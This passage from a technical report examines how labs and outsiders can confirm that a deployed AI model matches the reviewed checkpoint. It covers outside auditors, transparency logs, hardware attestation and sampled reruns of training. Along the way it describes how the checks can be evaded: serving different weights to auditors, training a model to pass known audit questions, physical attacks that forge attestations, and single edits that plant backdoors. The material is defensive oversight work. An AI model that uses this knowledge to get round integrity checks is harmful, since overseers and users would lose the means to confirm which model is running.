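Employees need a way to report without going through the person they are accusing. OpenAI's committee chair would be an obvious recipient because he doesn't sit on the company's board, but the California memorandum doesn't give employees a channel to reach him. A lab could let staff contact the veto holder directly and require that person to record what they did about each report. The lab should also prevent the executive from seeing who has looked up which provenance records. If only two people opened the record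 for C′ in the week before a complaint, the executive could guess who made it. If hundreds of employees could read release records as part of their ordinary work, guessing would be much harder, and more people would have a chance to notice the wrong digest.

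## Checks that the lab does not control

A committee or employee investigating a substituted model still depends on records that the lab's staff keep on the lab's machines. Outsiders can reduce this dependence by holding the approved digest, keeping their own evidence of what the lab recorded, supplying chips that sign statements about the software running on them, or repeating part of the computation. Each arrangement reduces the number of people at the lab who must be trusted, but requires trusting somebody else.

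### An outside verifier

Suppose an auditing firm holds the digest of the reviewed checkpoint C (7c1e…) and the expectations for its provenance. The lab sends the firm the records for each release, and the firm decides whether they pass. An executive who wants to release the substitute C′ (d48b…) can no longer order a subordinate to change the expectations or waive a check, because the people who make those decisions work for another company.

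If the lab publishes its weights, the firm can download the file and compute the digest itself. Customers of a hosted model receive only answers, so the firm needs another way to find out which weights produced them.

Identifiers from the provider have so far been little help in checking whether a model's weights have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI attached to its answers to identify the configuration behind them. They collected 11,600 responses to a fixed prompt from each of six model names between March and May 2026. Even the most stable name, a dated version from May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 18.8% of responses. The fingerprint covers the whole serving system, so these changes don't show that OpenAI altered any weights,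 but a verifier can't use the fingerprint to show that the weights stayed the same either. OpenAI now lists the field as deprecated.

The firm can learn more by comparing the answers with its own copy of the model. To choose the next token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the serving software typically adds random noise and picks the highest total. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and verifier use the same random seed, so both add the same noise. Let ℓ be a token's score, g its noise and T the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. If the provider sent token a and the verifier would have picked token b, the verifier computes

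δ = (ℓ_b + T·g_b) − (ℓ_a + T·g_a).

The result is zero when the tokens match and grows as the provider's choice becomes harder to explain. When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched, and rounding differences accounted for the rest. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish the full model from a 4-bit quantized copy almost perfectly.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs no shared seed. The test detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, a few minutes on a GPU and cents in fees.

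Both methods score the answers with a copy of the model, so they suit open models better than models whose weights a lab keeps secret. The lab could keep a copy in its own building on a machine that only the firm can operate, but somebody would have to guard that machine. The tests also measure ordinary behaviour, so a C′ that differs from C only on questions about the executive might pass them.

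A lab that recognises the firm's accounts could also use C to answer them and C′ to answer everyone else. To prevent this, auditors in *IMMACULATE* (2026) pose as customers and reveal themselves only after they receive an answer. By then the provider has committed to the scores behind that answer.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle make the copy unnecessary. The lab publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that the committed weights give a particular answer. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divide the calculation into chunks and fix the values that pass between them. The verifier waits until these values are fixed before selecting the chunks that the provider must prove.

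They tried this on Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023. Proving five of its 163 chunks took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. Two of the five always cover the prompt and the answer, and the verifier picks the other three at random from the remaining 161. If one of those 161 is false, the verifier has a 1.9% chance of picking it, and would need 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of finding it.

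The prototype also doesn't guarantee that its proofs hide the weights, and it proves an integer version of the model instead of the usual floating-point one. As Lim and Yong point out, a commitment identifies particular weights and not a product name, so the firm must separately confirm that the lab committed to C. The problem remains unsolved for a closed frontier model because the accurate tests need a copy of the weights and the proofs are too slow to cover everyday use.

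Even perfect evidence that the lab serves C is of little use if the evaluation of C was misleading. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) simulated a dishonest provider that knows the audit questions in advance. They chose training data that produced a model scoring over 99% on the audit and under 30% on new questions of the same kind. Commitments couldn't prevent this, because the provider never switched models. Evaluators should therefore draw fresh tests after the lab has committed to 7c1e….

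Using an outside firm as the verifier means trusting the firm's staff instead of the lab's release engineers. An executive could still use C′ inside the lab, where the firm doesn't check, or get a harmful change approved before the evaluation. If the executive can also choose and dismiss the firm, its auditors face much the same pressure as the lab's employees. The board or a regulator should choose and dismiss the firm instead, and the firm should be able to report to them directly.

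### Transparency logs

The firm can judge only the records it receives. A lab could show the firm one set and the board another, or delete a record after a dispute begins. Both are harder if the lab uses a transparency log, a public, append-only list in which outsiders can detect deletions and alterations. The lab can keep the records themselves private by logging only their digests, which anyone given a record can use to check that it has not changed since it was logged.

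The log works by combining digests in pairs. Suppose it has four entries with digests h₁ to h₄. Writing H for the hash function and a comma for joining two values, the operator computes

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄) and R₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄).

The operator then signs R₄, the root, which depends on every entry. (Log operators call a signed root a "checkpoint", but here that word always means saved weights.)

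An **inclusion proof** shows that the log contains the approval of C. If the approval is entry 3, the operator supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the approval to get h₃, computes h₃₄ and then the root, and compares the result with R₄. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of a million entries needs about 20.

A **consistency proof** shows that a longer log still begins with the old entries. When a log with four entries and root R₄ grows to eight entries, its new root is R₈ = H(R₄, h₅₆₇₈), where h₅₆₇₈ combines the digests of entries 5 to 8. A verifier who kept R₄ asks for h₅₆₇₈ and recomputes R₈. If somebody has since altered or removed entry 3, the result won't match the log's new root.

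A dishonest operator can still maintain two logs that each pass both tests, one for the board and one for the auditors. Documentation on pkg.go.dev, a site for the Go programming language, calls this a split view. The remedy is a **witness**, an independent party that remembers the last root it saw and checks a consistency proof for the next one before adding its own signature. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users can require signatures from several witnesses before accepting a root.

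The number of witness signatures that users require matters. If users accept signatures from any two of five witnesses, an operator could show one view to two witnesses and a conflicting view to two others, and all four could sign honestly. If users require three of five, two conflicting views need six signatures, so at least one witness must sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

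Independent witnesses are still scarce. According to transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*, ArmoredWitness was the first sustainable witness network that could serve many kinds of log, but it was backed by the reputation of a single team, Google's TrustFabric. On another page, transparency.dev lists Google witnesses in a staging environment and describes production ones as still in preparation. A lab that wants protection from its own chief executive could ask universities, rival companies or regulators to run witnesses as well.

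All these checks test how the log operates, not whether its entries are true. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that "lies can also be recorded in logs" and compares an unread log to security cameras that nobody watches. Somebody has to read the entries promptly. They also have to download all of them, because a log can't prove that a search returned every match. If the lab logs only digests, the reader also needs a right to see the underlying records. Without that right, the log can show that a record hasn't changed, but the reader can't tell whether it describes a harmful dataset.

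SLSA recommends that producers who publish an attestation outside the repository and registry enter its hash in a third-party log, but no SLSA level requires this. SLSA also describes such logs as "guaranteed to be immutable", which is too strong because the operator can alter its own log. The log guarantees only that others can detect changes if they check.

With a log, outsiders no longer have to trust the lab's record keepers not to delete or backdate an entry. Instead, they have to trust enough of the witnesses and depend on whoever reads the entries. An executive could leave C′ out of the log, so the deployment gate should reject any weights whose approval lacks an inclusion proof. The executive could still run C′ somewhere without a gate.

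### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation shows what a server is running, which a log can't do. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key. As the machine starts, the processor computes digests of the software it loads. The verifier sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the digests, which prevents anyone from replaying an old signed statement. The verifier then checks the manufacturer's certificate for the key and compares the digests with approved values.

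The same method can cover model weights. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash. It also signs the inputs and outputs of each computation, so an outside firm could confirm that an answer came from the weights with hash 7c1e… without receiving C.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes combining this with the two earlier mechanisms. A public agency would use a model to assess grant applications, and an independent verifier would compare the hardware's measurements with a list of approved hashes for the model, the prompt template and the software. The agency would record the list in a transparency log so that nobody could change it unnoticed. A lab could adopt the same design for its hosted models. Because the list includes the prompt, the verifier's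 check would also expose an unapproved prompt change like those at xAI.

#### The draft Build Environment track

The hardware measurements in SLSA's draft track are attestations of this kind. The table shows who or what a verifier still has to trust at each level.

| Draft level | What the verifier can confirm | Who or what remains trusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine image has signed provenance | The build platform and the provider of its machines |
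| 2 | The build environment started from the expected image | The provider of the machines and the control plane |
| 3 | Hardware also measured the host and protects the running build's memory | The chips, the control plane and anyone with physical access |

The draft lists three conditions for no longer trusting the control plane: a third party must verify the attestation, the control plane must have no back door into the build environment, and someone must consider the risk of tampered inputs. A lab that fears its own administrators should treat these as requirements. The draft also excludes vulnerabilities in software that legitimately belongs to the image, so an administrator who knows of an unfixed flaw could exploit it while every measurement stays correct.

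#### Atlas

*Atlas* comes from researchers at Intel Labs, and Intel sells the hardware that *Atlas* uses. Unlike SLSA, *Atlas* treats the producer as a possible attacker. Software running alongside the training job hashes every input and output and monitors the job's progress. A protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, supplies the key that signs each record, which includes the digests of the records for its inputs. A modified version of Sigstore's public log stores the records.

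The researchers tried it on two fine-tuning jobs, one using BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the other using models that rank search results. Training took less than 8% longer, mainly because the system had to create records. Caching cut verification time by up to half.

The researchers call these results preliminary, and the figure is weak evidence about frontier training. Atlas protects data transfers between the main processor and the GPUs, but the paper describes support for attesting GPUs as a remaining obstacle, and GPUs do nearly all the computation in a large run. The paper also lists support for distributed training as future work.

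#### A deployed system

Apple already uses attestation at scale in Private Cloud Compute, a system announced in 2024 that handles AI requests from customers' devices on servers with Apple chips. The device encrypts each request so that only servers with attested software can read it, and the device accepts only software versions that appear in a public transparency log. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect, and it removed the remote login tools that administrators would normally use.

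This is good evidence that a large company can run an AI service without giving its administrators the usual access. But Apple built the system to protect customers' data, not to prove that the weights in use passed a particular evaluation. Customers also still rely on one company, Apple, to design the chips, write the software and run the service.

#### When the lab owns the machines

In 2025, several teams of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this kind of protection by placing inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. In some of the attacks, they recovered keys used to sign attestations, which let them produce genuine-looking attestations for unprotected software. The affected hardware included the types of Intel and AMD processor that SLSA's draft names as examples for level 3.

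Manufacturers generally don't promise to stop physical attacks, and both SLSA's draft and *Atlas* exclude such attacks. This is reasonable for a customer who rents machines from a large cloud provider and mainly fears remote attackers, but it is a serious weakness if the lab owns the building, because an executive can send a trusted engineer into the server room. Ristea and Mavroudis also warn that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

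A lab could reduce the risk by keeping the servers that attest releases in another company's building, with locked cabinets and cameras that the lab's staff can't switch off. An executive would then need an accomplice at the other company.

Hardware attestation can remove remote administrators from the trusted set, but it adds the chip manufacturer and everyone with physical access to the machines. It also covers only the machines that someone checks. An executive could run C′ on older servers that don't support attestation, or use an approved but harmful configuration for training on fully attested ones.

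### Independent reproduction

If a lab repeats its quantization on a second platform, the issuer of a verification summary can record this. The issuer may add the SLSA property `SLSA_BUILD_REPRODUCED` if an artifact has provenance from at least two independently operated build platforms that the issuer trusts.

The definition doesn't explain what "independently operated" means. Two clusters at the same lab may have separate administrators but will have the same chief executive. To guard against an order from that executive, the second platform should belong to another organisation, which would then have access to the weights.

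#### Why two training runs differ

Few organisations could afford to repeat a frontier training run, and the result would usually differ anyway. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random weights end with different and equally valid models. Even runs with the same starting weights can end differently, because GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel and different chips group the numbers differently, which can change the rounded total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first.

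In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this variation by fixing the order of every sum, batch of data and random draw. Training their 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens took 48 GPUs about a month. They published the data, the code, a hash for each step and a saved state every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a single step on an ordinary computer, even one with a different make of chip, and should get exactly the same bits.

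No single machine could replay the whole run in a reasonable time, so the project asks many volunteers to check different steps. This can reveal training on undisclosed data, but the exactness it requires made training take about five times as much computing time as with optimised standard software. If that ratio held for a frontier model, a three-month run would take 15 months on the same machines.

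The training and the audit also rely on the same proprietary math library. A flaw in it could affect both in the same way, and the hashes would still match.

#### Rerunning a random sample

An auditor can save money by rerunning only part of a job. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes audits of fine-tuning in which the provider records every step and regularly saves the full state of the run. When training ends, the provider seals the records so that later changes can be detected. The auditor then picks steps at random, loads the nearest earlier saved state for each and repeats the calculation. In separate tests, the researchers reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

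The seal has to come before the draw, or a dishonest provider could alter only the steps that the auditor will skip. Lim and Yong found a related weakness in their system. When the provider's records alone determined the draw, a provider could keep trying new sets of false records until the draw missed the false part. On GPT-2, a small older model, it could try a new set every 12.5 milliseconds. Basing the draw on random numbers that an independent source publishes after the seal prevents this. Entering the seal in a transparency log would help show whether it came before the random numbers.

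Suppose a run has N recorded segments, somebody has altered k of them, and the auditor reruns s at random. If a rerun always exposes an alteration, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s segments from N. With 1,000 segments and 50 reruns, the auditor catches a single altered segment 5% of the time. With ten altered segments, the chance is

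1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 941/991) ≈ 40%.

| Altered segments out of 1,000 | 50 rerun | 250 rerun | 950 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a provider that cheats throughout a run to save money, but poor at catching an insider who needs to interfere only once. If an administrator edits the weights during segment 400, every later segment can be calculated correctly from the edited weights, and only a rerun of segment 400 would reveal the change. Donaghy and colleagues make a similar objection to partial checks, because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

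The auditor could focus on suspicious segments. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by unusual changes in the loss and in the size of the weight updates. The most suspicious group contained 9 of the 15 steps where they had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped an update. Compared with random sampling, the ranking cut median audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests but raised it by 38% in a test with skipped updates. The provider supplies these measurements, so a careful attacker could make them look normal. A sensible auditor would combine the ranking with a random sample of the rest and always rerun the segments around human interventions.

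A rerun also has to reproduce the arithmetic exactly to expose every alteration. If honest reruns differ slightly, the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide a change among them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports this gap in checks of models' answers computed in bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in AI. Using 32-bit numbers instead reduced the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but a model then needs twice the memory.

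When a second operator repeats part of the process, outsiders no longer have to trust one platform's administrators for that part. They do have to trust that the two operators don't conspire and that the software they share is sound. The lab has to trust the auditor with its model and data. Xia and colleagues exclude from their scope harmful data that the provider openly records. An executive could get such data approved, and a second platform would then reproduce C′ perfectly.

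### Choosing among the four

A lab could start with the log, which costs little and preserves evidence for all the other checks. It could then have an outside firm approve each release and a second operator repeat the quantization and packaging. Next, it could add attested servers for hosted models, because the firm otherwise has no practical way to see which weights are in use. Sampled reruns of training are a longer-term project.

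| Mechanism | Cost | Maturity | Remaining trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside verifier** | Moderate for published weights; high for proofs about hosted models | Ready for published weights; unsolved for closed models without attested hardware | The verifier's staff, whoever appoints them, and the evaluation behind the approved digest |
| **Transparency log** | Low: a digest for each record, plus people to read the entries | Used for website certificates for over a decade; few independent witnesses | Enough honest witnesses, attentive readers, and a gate that rejects unlogged weights |
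| **Hardware attestation** | Under 8% extra training time in small tests; substantial engineering at scale | Deployed for AI services; early for large training runs; still a draft in SLSA | The chip manufacturer, the approved software, and everyone with physical access |
| **Independent reproduction** | Low for quantization; about five times the normal cost for exactly repeatable training in *OPEN-1B* | Feasible for short builds; shown for small training runs and samples of fine-tuning | The second operator, software that both platforms use, and the people who approve the data |
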